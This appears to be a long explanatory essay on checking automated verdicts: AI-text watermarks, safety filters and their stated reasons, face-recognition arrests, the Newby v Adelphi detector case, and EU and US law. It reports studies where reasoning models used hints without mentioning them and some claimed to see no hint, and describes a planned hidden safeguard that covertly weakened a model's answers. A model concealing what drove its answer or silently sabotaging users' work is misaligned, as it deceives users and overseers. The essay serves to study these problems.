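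A detected Claude watermark is evidence that Claude produced at least some of the wording, but it doesn't show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude tidied or translated it. When Claude only proofreads, the mark is limited to its corrections, so a detector will often miss it. A school that allows translation but bans ghostwriting can't use the mark to tell the two apart.

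The mark doesn't identify the user either, at least in the published version of SynthID-Text. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could secretly give each customer a different key, and that no outside test could rule this out. Someone who worked out which words a key makes more likely could also add the mark to text the model didn't generate.

Text without a detectable mark could come from a person, an older model or a model without a watermark. It could also be too short for the mark to be detected, or a second model could have rewritten it. Light editing usually leaves the mark detectable, but a full paraphrase or a translation can remove it. Google's released detector has a third output, "uncertain", for scores between its two thresholds.

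Most people can't run these tests on Claude's text. Anthropic says its detector is available to eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, researchers and educational institutions, and to selected companies. A university could get access while a student it accuses could not. The student would have to trust Anthropic's threshold, and Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published how it calibrates its detector. Other watermark designs let anyone check for the mark without being able to forge it.

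Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He asked the model to write out a number and then choose one of four words, such as fruits, to see whether the digits influenced the choice. Ten versions of a published test found nothing in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked. A redesigned test found a strong influence in Fable 5.1 and little in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An unmarked model from another company also showed about as strong an influence. After Anthropic added the watermark to both of the other Claude models, one of them developed the same pattern, which makes the watermark a likely explanation but doesn't prove it.

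### Claims with no known witness

Some claims have no known witness because they concern something outside the input. A message can show that its author asked how a toxin works, but not what the author plans to do with the answer. A classifier could supply a witness only for a narrower claim about that message, for example by quoting the sentence that names the toxin. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to claims that are definitely true or false and for which evidence is available, which excludes contested judgments.

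Unmarked text raises a similar problem. A person could in principle have written any text that a model produces. A checker that reads only the text gets the same input either way and must give the same answer, so it can't prove who wrote it. A person could also produce watermarked text by chance, but someone with the watermark's key can calculate how unlikely that is. Without a key, we can only estimate this from a detector's record on other texts.

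A witness for AI authorship would therefore have to come from another source, such as the model's past answers, if the AI company kept them. The company could search for an answer that contained the same passage and was older than the student's submission. That answer would work like a matched source for plagiarism, although the student might have written the passage first and asked the model to correct it.

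Even this kind of search would not be enough to show that a student wrote an unmarked essay without AI, because it would have to cover every model the student could have used, including any that ran on the student's laptop and left no record with a company.

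## Testing the reasons a model gives for its output

A classifier that can't supply a witness may still give a reason for its output. That reason may be unfaithful, meaning that something else produced the output, or it may describe the case correctly without making the output true.

The refusal rule described earlier gave faithful reasons even for its four wrong flags, because a stock phrase did trigger them. A filter can also give an unfaithful reason for a correct flag. For example, it might flag a message because of the language it is written in, but cite a policy that the message does break. A reviewer can confirm that the message breaks the policy, but the cited reason is a poor guide to what the filter will do with the next message. Someone deciding a single case mainly needs a reason that supports the claim, but deciding whether to rely on the filter without review requires a faithful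 one.

### What classifiers offer as reasons

The simplest reason a classifier can give for its output is the name of a policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and also returns the policy concerned, such as "violence", with a confidence score. The paper's benchmark results cover only the safe or unsafe label, so they don't show how often the filter names the right policy.

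The policy a filter names may also not be the real cause of a flag. An early version of the filter was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The released filter was trained on both, but its smaller version still wrongly flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, compared with 16% in European and Semitic ones.

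Other classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a label. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConsisGuard* that this reasoning must apply the policy correctly and that the label must follow from it. Sometimes a classifier describes a serious harm and then outputs "safe", or describes a harmless request and outputs "unsafe". The researchers had a language model score both requirements from 1 to 10, and their training method raised one model's average on users' prompts from 8.0 to 9.4. But consistent reasoning doesn't guarantee better labels. In one comparison, a rival training method scored higher on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but produced slightly worse labels.

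A third kind of reason is a highlighted passage. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a classifier trained to list the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe. The list is easier to test than a paragraph of reasoning because a reviewer can delete the phrases and run the classifier again.

An explanation can list the evidence for and against a claim, with a weight for each piece. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain predictions using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A positive weight favours the claim and a negative one counts against it. Because the weights are logarithms, they can be added. With logarithms to base 2, a suspicious phrase that is eight times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones has a weight of +3. If a stated professional purpose is a quarter as common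 in harmful requests containing that phrase as in harmless ones containing it, its weight is −2. The total is +1, which doubles the odds of harm. At a base rate of 5%, the probability of harm rises to about 9.5%. A reviewer who saw only the highlighted phrase would miss that the stated purpose counts against the flag.

### "I know", "I may know" and "I don't know"

Similar cases in the training data can also serve as reasons for a classifier's output. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) built an "epistemic classifier" on this idea in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. They wanted a reason to rely on each output, which average accuracy doesn't give.

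One classifier first gets a label for a new case from an ordinary neural network. At a few selected layers, it then finds all the training cases whose activations lie within a fixed distance of the new case's, and compares their labels with the network's label.

- **"I know"** means that every layer has such neighbours and all of them have the predicted label.
- **"I may know"** means that every layer has neighbours, but their labels are mixed and include the predicted one.
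- **"I don't know"** means that at least one layer has no neighbours, or that no neighbour has the predicted label.

Virani and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which accepts any output whose confidence is above a threshold. They tested both methods on handwritten digits and traffic signs, using the original images and versions with small changes designed to fool the network.

| Images | Threshold: "I know" | Of those, right | Neighbours: "I know" | Of those, right |
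|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 62% | 99.8% | 59% | 99.7% |
| Altered digits | 85% | 2.6% | 0% | none |
| Ordinary traffic signs | 47% | 100% | 49% | 99.9% |
| Altered traffic signs | 63% | 6.4% | 14% | 1.5% |

On ordinary images the two methods did about equally well. On altered digits, the confidence threshold accepted 85% of the outputs, nearly all of them wrong, while the neighbour method accepted none. On altered traffic signs, the neighbour method accepted 14%, and nearly all of those were wrong too. It also did not return "I know" for 41% of ordinary digits, although the network was right about 91% of those.

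According to Virani and colleagues, the biggest difficulty is that cases can be mathematically close but differ in meaning. A question about investigating arson may be close to requests for help committing arson because they share vocabulary. If the training data contained only the harmful requests, the method could return "I know" for a wrong flag. HaloGuard's training data includes a harmless counterpart for each kind of harmful request, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose. With such data, the method would be more likely to return "I may know" for the same question.

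### Four tests of one flagged request

Suppose a filter flags this request: "I'm writing up a warehouse fire for an insurer. What pour pattern would show that someone used an accelerant?" The filter names its violence policy, highlights "pour pattern" and "accelerant", and writes that the user wants help with arson. A reviewer can run altered versions of the request through the filter, which flags anything scoring 0.5 or more. (The scores are invented.)

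| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 |
| "Pour pattern" and "accelerant" deleted | 0.22 |
| "For an insurer" deleted | 0.90 |
| Same terms, but the writer plans to burn down the warehouse | 0.94 |
| Same purpose in plain words: "How can I tell whether someone set the fire?" | 0.15 |

The first test is to delete the highlighted words. Deleting them lowers the score by 0.69, while deleting a phrase that wasn't highlighted barely changes it, so the highlighting is faithful. The comparison matters because deleting almost anything can garble a short request and change its score. The reviewer should also delete all the highlighted words together, since one remaining suspicious term may be enough for a flag.

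Islam and colleagues ran this test on ARBITER. They deleted the first one, two, three or all of the highlighted phrases and measured the average fall in the probability of "unsafe". They conclude that ARBITER relies on the phrases it highlights. But they tested only correct flags, and a reviewer handling a complaint also needs to know whether the reasons for wrong flags are faithful.

The second test is to change only the feature cited as decisive in the written reason, which here was that the user wants help with arson. Changing the purpose to arson raises the score by only 0.03, while keeping the purpose and removing the technical terms lowers it by 0.76. The filter responds to vocabulary, so its written reason is unfaithful even though its highlighting is accurate. The reviewer can also change something that should be irrelevant. For example, changing the language of the request would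 have exposed the fault in HaloGuard's early design.

In the third test, the reviewer reads the policy and checks whether the request breaks it, which doesn't require access to the filter. In HaloGuard's published example, the relevant entry covers "choosing, obtaining, and applying flammable substances" to make a fire worse. It lists analyzing fire investigation reports as a legitimate use that is easy to mistake for a violation. Taken at face value, the request doesn't break the policy, so the flag is wrong.

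HaloGuard's developers checked 1,420 cases in this way where their filter and a benchmark disagreed. They judged the benchmark's label wrong in 51% of the cases, the filter wrong in 46%, and the rest ambiguous. They blamed the benchmark for 77% of the filter's apparent misses, which favors their own product, but for only 3% of its apparent false positives. The second finding is more credible because it counts against their product.

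A reviewer should also check whether the filter has learned the clause it is applying. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, added a clause that forbids an AI model to agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers trained without that clause detected violations of it about 12 percentage points less often than violations of clauses they had been trained on. Sandoval and Topcu then trained probes to predict from a classifier's activations when its label conflicts with the written policy. Reversing the labels that the probes flagged caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. A language model, which mostly agreed with human annotators, decided which labels were right.

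The fourth test is to ask for the best reason for the opposite answer. Here, the best argument for the flag is that an arsonist could ask the same question to learn which traces to avoid, and that anyone can claim to work for an insurer. HaloGuard's arson category includes evading detection, so the flag would be right if that claim were false. The reviewer can't tell from the request alone, but now knows to find out whether the user works for an insurer.

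For every prompt, ARBITER writes the strongest harmless interpretation and the strongest harmful one, compares them, and gives a label. Two annotators read 200 of these comparisons and found that the conclusion matched the label in about 85% of them. In the other 15% or so, a reviewer who read only the comparison would have been unable to predict the label. Some of those comparisons may have reached the limit of 40 tokens, perhaps 30 words, before reaching a conclusion.

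### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

Most experiments change something in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions the change. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Answers also vary by chance, so researchers need enough questions to distinguish the hint's effect from random variation.

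In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models trained to reason at length often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some models wrote that they saw no hint in the question.

If a model mentions improper influences on its answers only 20% of the time, the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that there was no such influence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something improper influenced the answer, and the model never mentions such an influence when there wasn't one. Finding no mention lowers the chance only to 44%.

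Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the experiment used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. It also cites a 2026 finding that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

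To find out whether a model needs its reasoning, researchers can interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways to do this:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same each time, the reasoning probably had little to do with it.

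Safety filters may often fall into that group, because many of their decisions are easy. Islam and colleagues trained one version of their classifier to give a label and highlighted phrases without any reasoning. On the three datasets that matched its training, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was only 0.9 to 3.2 points below ARBITER's. ARBITER's training method also differed in other ways, so the reasoning may account for only part of that gap. This shows that a filter can do nearly as well without reasoning, although it doesn't prove that ARBITER's reasoning has no effect on its labels.

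*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a filter, a successor to ARBITER, that computes its label without writing anything and can reconstruct a written explanation on request. The reconstructions closely resemble ARBITER's reasoning, with a similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, where 1 is identical in meaning. This similarity shows that they imitate ARBITER's text well, but it isn't evidence that the same considerations produced the new filter's label.

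### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Even a faithful explanation can do harm if it makes people trust wrong outputs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues report that studies often find that practitioners misunderstand and over-trust the tools that explain models. In their own study, most of the ten practitioners could use the explanations to answer questions about a model, but the study had no comparison group without explanations.

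In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

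Bansal and colleagues, also in 2021, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations didn't improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Both experiments used simpler explanations than a current language model can write. A fluent paragraph could be more persuasive, or it could contain an obvious error that alerts the reader, so an organisation should test its own reviewers. It can mix flags it knows are wrong into their work and compare how often they accept right and wrong flags, with and without explanations.

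Suppose reviewers accept 80% of correct flags and 50% of incorrect ones without explanations, and 90% and 65% with explanations. They accept more correct flags with explanations, but the likelihood ratio of their approval drops from 1.6 to about 1.4, so their approval is weaker evidence that a flag is correct. A survey asking whether the explanations were helpful would probably not detect this.

### Opaque classifiers in serious cases

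Some researchers think nobody should use an opaque classifier for a serious decision if a readable one would do as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the reader usually can't tell which. Rudin also denies that opaque models are always more accurate. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a risk score with 137 inputs.

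The philosopher Alex John London argued in the same year that this is too demanding. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, which is close to computational reliabilism, careful testing can matter more than an explanation.

Rudin would allow an opaque model where no readable one performs as well, and she concedes that readable models can take more work to build. London concedes that opaque systems should be limited to the specific tasks on which tests have shown them to be accurate.

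Their positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. For parole or loans, where the inputs are a table of facts about a person, a readable model may well be good enough. For essays and chat messages, the readable option is often as crude as the refusal rule. Virani and colleagues' method also needs testing. Its "I know" answers deserve trust on ordinary digits because they were right 99.7% of the time, which is also a track record, although for a narrower group of cases.

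The strongest remaining argument for readable models is that people can find mistakes in their own cases. With a short list of rules, a prisoner can check whether the number of past offences is right and work out whether correcting it would change the result. With COMPAS, he might find a mistake among the 137 entries but be unable to show that it mattered. A defender of opaque models could propose letting him rerun the program with the corrected entry, which would answer his question without anyone having to understand how the program works.

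## Corroborating a flag and giving the person a hearing

A prisoner who corrects an entry in his file gives the court information that was missing from the program's input. Witnesses, documents and the accused person's own account can also supply missing information about any flag. When a wrong verdict would do serious harm, someone should usually look for such evidence before acting on the flag.

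In the earlier school example, a false accusation counted as 20 times as bad as a missed case, and investigating was the best option for any probability between 50% and 97.5%. A flag that is 91% likely to be right falls inside that range, so it should lead only to an inquiry. The inquiry is worth doing only if its result could change the decision.

### What makes further evidence independent

Evidence that someone gathers after a flag adds to it only if the evidence could have come out the other way and the flag didn't shape it. A flag can shape evidence by determining whom investigators look at, how they set up a test or how they interpret the result. In terms of Bayes' rule, the investigators need the likelihood ratio of the new evidence among flagged cases:

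P(evidence | claim true, flag) / P(evidence | claim false, flag)

If a check would confirm every flag, true or false, this ratio is 1 and the check adds nothing.

Suppose a teacher asks several students to explain their essays without knowing which essays the detector flagged. In this invented example, 10% of the students who wrote their own essays explain them badly, compared with 70% of those who used AI, so a bad explanation has a likelihood ratio of 7. If a flag has a 91% chance of being right, a bad explanation raises the odds from about 10 to 1 to about 70 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. Given the harms of error described above, that is high enough to justify an accusation. A good explanation lowers the probability to 77%.

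Now suppose the teacher knows about the flag and treats every hesitation as a sign of guilt. She judges 50% of the honest students' explanations bad, and 80% of the dishonest students'. The ratio drops to 1.6, and a bad explanation raises the probability only to 94%. The teacher's notes might be the same in both cases, so the school also needs to know what she had been told beforehand.

### A line-up built around the software's candidate

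In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The police later arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon has sued the city, two officers and the sheriff. The account below comes from the ACLU complaint, so it is Dillon's side and not a court's findings.

A policeman used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The photographs showed the man's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran images of about that quality through a face recognition program and reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features." Such a score isn't a probability, and a search of a large database can return a lookalike even if the culprit isn't in the database.

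The lead officer then ordered a photo line-up. In January 2024, a colleague showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of Dillon and five of "fillers", people the police knew to be innocent. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The application for an arrest warrant reported both results and noted that she had picked the same man the face recognition search had returned.

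The program's match and the witness's choice were not independent evidence. The program had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the police then chose fillers who resembled Dillon. So he probably looked more like the culprit than any of the fillers did, whether or not he was guilty, and a witness comparing six faces with her memory would tend to pick him.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the suspect 60% of the time if he is the culprit. If the police found an innocent suspect through a tip unrelated to his looks, she picks him 5% of the time, so her choice has a likelihood ratio of 12. If they found him by searching millions of faces for the closest match, she might pick him 40% of the time, which gives a ratio of only 1.5. In the earlier database example, a match left the suspect about 9% likely to be the culprit. Her picking him would raise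 that to 55% with a ratio of 12, but only to 13% with a ratio of 1.5.

The line-up therefore only partly repeats the first error. The manager could have picked a filler or nobody, and she might have remembered something that the photographs didn't show. The complaint goes further and says that her choice "merely repeated" the match, but it gives no figure for how often witnesses reject a lookalike. It does say that in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array. The rate can't be worked out from those cases, because when a witness rejects a lookalike, there is usually no wrongful arrest to count.

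The manager's evidence was also less favourable to the police than it looked. She hadn't seen or heard everything that passed between the man and the girl, but she said he was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. That makes her memory of his face more credible, but it also counts heavily in Dillon's favour, because he lived 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's.

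### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

The police could have used better evidence, and had already collected some of it. The day before the line-up, the lead officer asked for the county's licence plate reader records for the day of the incident and the days before and after. The plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's two vehicles.

This check met both conditions. A record of Dillon's truck in the county would have been strong evidence against him, and the face match had no influence on what the cameras recorded. A blank result is weaker evidence in his favor, because the cameras don't cover every road and he could have travelled some other way. If the cameras would have recorded his truck half the time had he been guilty, the blank result halves the odds that he is guilty.

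The officer had also telephoned Dillon, who denied everything and said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach. A bare denial is almost worthless as evidence because guilty people deny things too. But Dillon also said he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, which the officer could have looked for in the footage. According to the complaint, the officer neither did this nor asked McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, though the man in the footage had apparently ordered through the app.

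The warrant application left out the plate search, the phone call, the poor quality of the photographs, and the fact that the man was a regular while Dillon lived hundreds of miles away. Leaving out contrary results changes how much weight the remaining ones deserve. If an investigator runs three independent checks that each wrongly implicate an innocent person 10% of the time, at least one will do so 27% of the time, and a judge who sees only that result can't know about the other two checks.

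A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, 2024. Prosecutors dropped all charges 59 days later.

The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written rule that face recognition results are "strictly investigative leads". It required officers to act on the agency's own identification and "not solely" on the software's, but it didn't define the agency's own identification. An officer could easily think that a line-up was enough. Detroit and Indiana have a more useful rule, which forbids an arrest based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo line-up, so officers there also need a different kind of evidence.

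### A licence that couldn't clear its owner

In Dillon's case the match influenced which evidence the police created. In Reno, Nevada, it influenced how an officer read evidence that already existed.

Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes the arrest of Jason Killinger in September 2023. A casino's face recognition system matched him to a man it had banned for falling asleep on its property. Killinger was carrying several identity documents with a different name from the banned man's, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph.

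The officer, Richard Jager, rang his sergeant about the conflict. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger to establish his identity from his fingerprints. Jager suspected that an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department had helped Killinger get a genuine licence in a false name.

Such a conspiracy is possible, but a man is unlikely to go to that much trouble to get back into a casino where he once fell asleep. The theory also made the licence useless as a check, because if Jager could explain away a genuine document with a conspiracy, no document Killinger produced could have cleared him. Before checking a flag, an investigator should decide what result would count against it.

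Fingerprints were a much better check, because they don't depend on what someone's face looks like and could have confirmed or contradicted the flag. But the sergeant planned to arrest Killinger before checking them, and Killinger says he spent several hours in handcuffs. Checking his identity this way caused much of the harm that the check was supposed to prevent. An officer could have first checked the licence number with the state.

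Jager later testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a face match needs corroboration and there was none. Killinger settled with the casino, and in March 2026 a judge let him add the city to his lawsuit over how it trained officers. City attorneys had said the casino's software was so reliable that the police asked the casino for help identifying suspects. Even if the software was reliable on average, the licence the officer had at the casino was specific evidence about this match.

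### What the court decided in Newby v Adelphi

Universities face the same problem with AI-text detectors. Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for a history essay in November 2024. Judge Randy Sue Marber's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) describes what happened next.

Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. His professor ran it through the detector Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%. This score is the share of the text that Turnitin attributes to AI, so 100% doesn't mean certainty. The professor reported Newby for using AI and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity.

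Even what Newby claimed was unclear. According to the professor's report, Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly, which corrects English and can also generate text. His petition says he denied using Grammarly to write the essay. Both accounts could be true if he used it only for corrections, but then the university had to decide whether corrections broke its rules.

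Newby objected in writing on the day of the report. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. On December 3, the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for classes.

The next day, the professor emailed Newby. He had expected Lacombe's team to "make their own decision", but the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless he contested the claim again. According to the office's notice, though, the professor had already judged the evidence. It isn't clear who decided that a detector's flag should count as a verdict.

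Newby appealed to Lacombe, who refused the appeal two days later. Lacombe wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and found that it met their standards of evidence. Newby then sued.

American courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. Marber asked only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and whether it had substantially followed its own rules. She annulled the finding on four grounds:

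- The professor's email "undermines both the strength and substance" of the accusation, which left the finding and the refused appeal without a valid basis.
- Adelphi's code of conduct entitles students to an adviser of their choice, and Newby didn't get one. Adelphi argued that only its separate code on academic integrity applied, but Marber held that the conduct code covered plagiarism cases too.
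- The conduct code promises a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision on the preponderance of the relevant information. Lacombe hadn't considered the results from the two other detectors.
- Lacombe had issued the decision and also ruled on the appeal, which made the promised right of appeal meaningless.

She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and withdraw the penalty, but she didn't grant his request for tuition, fees and costs.

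Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin, or AI detectors in general, are accurate. She also did not find that Newby wrote the essay, so the opinion doesn't prove either point. Much of the opinion also depends on promises Adelphi had made, so a university that offers no right to an adviser wouldn't lose on that ground.

I think the ground based on the email is the weakest. In the passages Marber quotes, the professor doesn't say he now believes Newby. He advises Newby to tell Lacombe again that he disagrees and that the essay wasn't written with AI, but this could just summarize Newby's position. The email is better evidence that nobody had clearly taken responsibility for the decision.

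The ground about the other detectors is stronger, although their results didn't prove that Newby was innocent. An accused student's family could try many detectors and report only the ones that clear him. But suppose, again with invented rates, that each detector clears 20% of AI essays and 95% of human ones, and that the odds were already 10 to 1 that AI wrote the essay. Two clear results would lower the probability that AI wrote it from 91% to about 31% if the detectors err independently, and to about 68% if the second always repeats the first. Evidence that could change the probability that much deserves a response, even if the response only explains why the evidence isn't good enough.

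Three detectors could not settle whether Newby had used AI, because they all analyzed the same text. The tutor who had helped with the essay might have known how Newby wrote it. The tutor's account could have supported or contradicted the flag, regardless of how AI-like the prose was. Nothing in the opinion indicates that the university asked for one.

### A verdict that users couldn't see

Newby at least knew about the accusation, but when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, some of its users couldn't have known that a classifier had flagged them.

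Flags for biology and cybersecurity openly sent the user to an older model. Another safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or building the systems that train them. According to the original safety report, quoted in Willison's (2026) *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make Fable less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity.

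Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests or more. AI companies may well send far more than average, which would lower that share, but a user at one of them could still encounter the safeguard often.

Hiding the verdict makes each false positive more harmful. A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame the question or spend a week building on bad advice. Hiding the verdict also removes a source of information about errors, because users can't report a wrong flag they don't know about. Anthropic said that the hidden safeguard had very few false positives, but users had no way to tell the company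 about any it had missed.

Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the covert limit "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the next day Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic made the best argument for secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, while a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and make fewer mistakes. Notifying people also helps attackers, because they learn which attempts failed. But Anthropic already gave notice for biology and cybersecurity, where a miss could do more immediate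 harm, so it would have needed a reason to treat AI development differently.

The June 11 revision of Anthropic's safety report, *System Card* (2026), describes the replacement. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent Opus model and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal by default, with a category for the reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. The visible safeguard could still do less harm, even with many more mistakes, if a hidden false positive wastes a week of a user's time and a visible one wastes ten minutes.

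A category still gives a developer little notice. The developer learns that someone could dispute the flag, but not which part of the request caused it.

### What the law requires now

The European Union has the most developed rules on notice and reasons. Article 22 of its 2016 data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions needed for a contract and decisions made with the person's consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

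The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a 2025 case settled much of what that means. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (a translated title, where "must not" means "need not"), a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

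*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its February 27 ruling, says that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, adds that the customer must be able to tell which personal data was used in the decision. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that neither general principles nor a complex formula is enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

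The Court also suggested that a company could tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is similar to letting a prisoner rerun a risk score with a corrected entry. Unlike a statement that her score was too low, it gives the customer something to check.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person gives the final approval. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A university official who approves every flag might be in a similar position to that lender.

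A different EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers content moderation. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it generally has to give the user a statement of reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, and they can't let software alone decide them.

The United States has no general equivalent, but its federal courts use a rule of evidence, Rule 702, to test whether an expert's methods are reliable. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Jesse Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, describes a gap in this rule. A witness who merely "pressed the button" could present a face recognition result without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to that witness, who isn't an expert.

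In 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close the gap. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that machine-generated evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's testimony, with an exception for simple instruments such as thermometers. Some critics said the draft would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others thought it would favour the side that could afford technical experts.

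The committee has since rewritten the draft to require notice to the other side and, normally, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the committee's proposed commentary, courts should usually reject output from a process nobody can explain, but an expert could overcome that objection by showing a low error rate. This is fairly close to London's view that careful testing can matter more than an explanation.

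Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. Experts who met the committee in Boston on October 15 had trouble distinguishing AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

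Even if the courts adopted the rule, it would govern evidence at trial. The federal rules of evidence don't apply to applications for arrest warrants, and Dillon's case ended before any trial. The rule also wouldn't apply to a university's disciplinary office or a company's safety filter. In those cases, an American often depends on what the institution has promised, as Newby did.

### The record of a verdict

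Both the person contesting a verdict and whoever hears the appeal need to know what the institution relied on. In a 2015 drug case in Jacksonville, detectives conceded that they had never received the photographs of the other people a face search had returned. According to the ACLU complaint, the sheriff's current rules don't require a record of the images searched, the algorithm, the number of candidates or what the police were told. The commentary on Rule 707 would have courts ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

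Here is what a school might record about one essay. The details are invented, and the detector is the one from the earlier examples.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI wrote most of the essay. (The school allows AI spelling and grammar correction.) |
| Input | The essay text without its header or the question, saved as submitted |
| Version and threshold | Version 4.2, score 0.97, threshold 0.80 |
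| Error rates | False positive rate 1%, detection rate 90%, from a test of this version on earlier student essays |
| Probability before other evidence | 91%, assuming that AI wrote a tenth of the school's essays |
| Other evidence | The document history shows three hours of gradual writing and revision |
| Student's reply | She wrote it herself, used a spelling checker and offered the document history |
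| Decision | No accusation, with the names of the person who decided and the different person who would hear an appeal |

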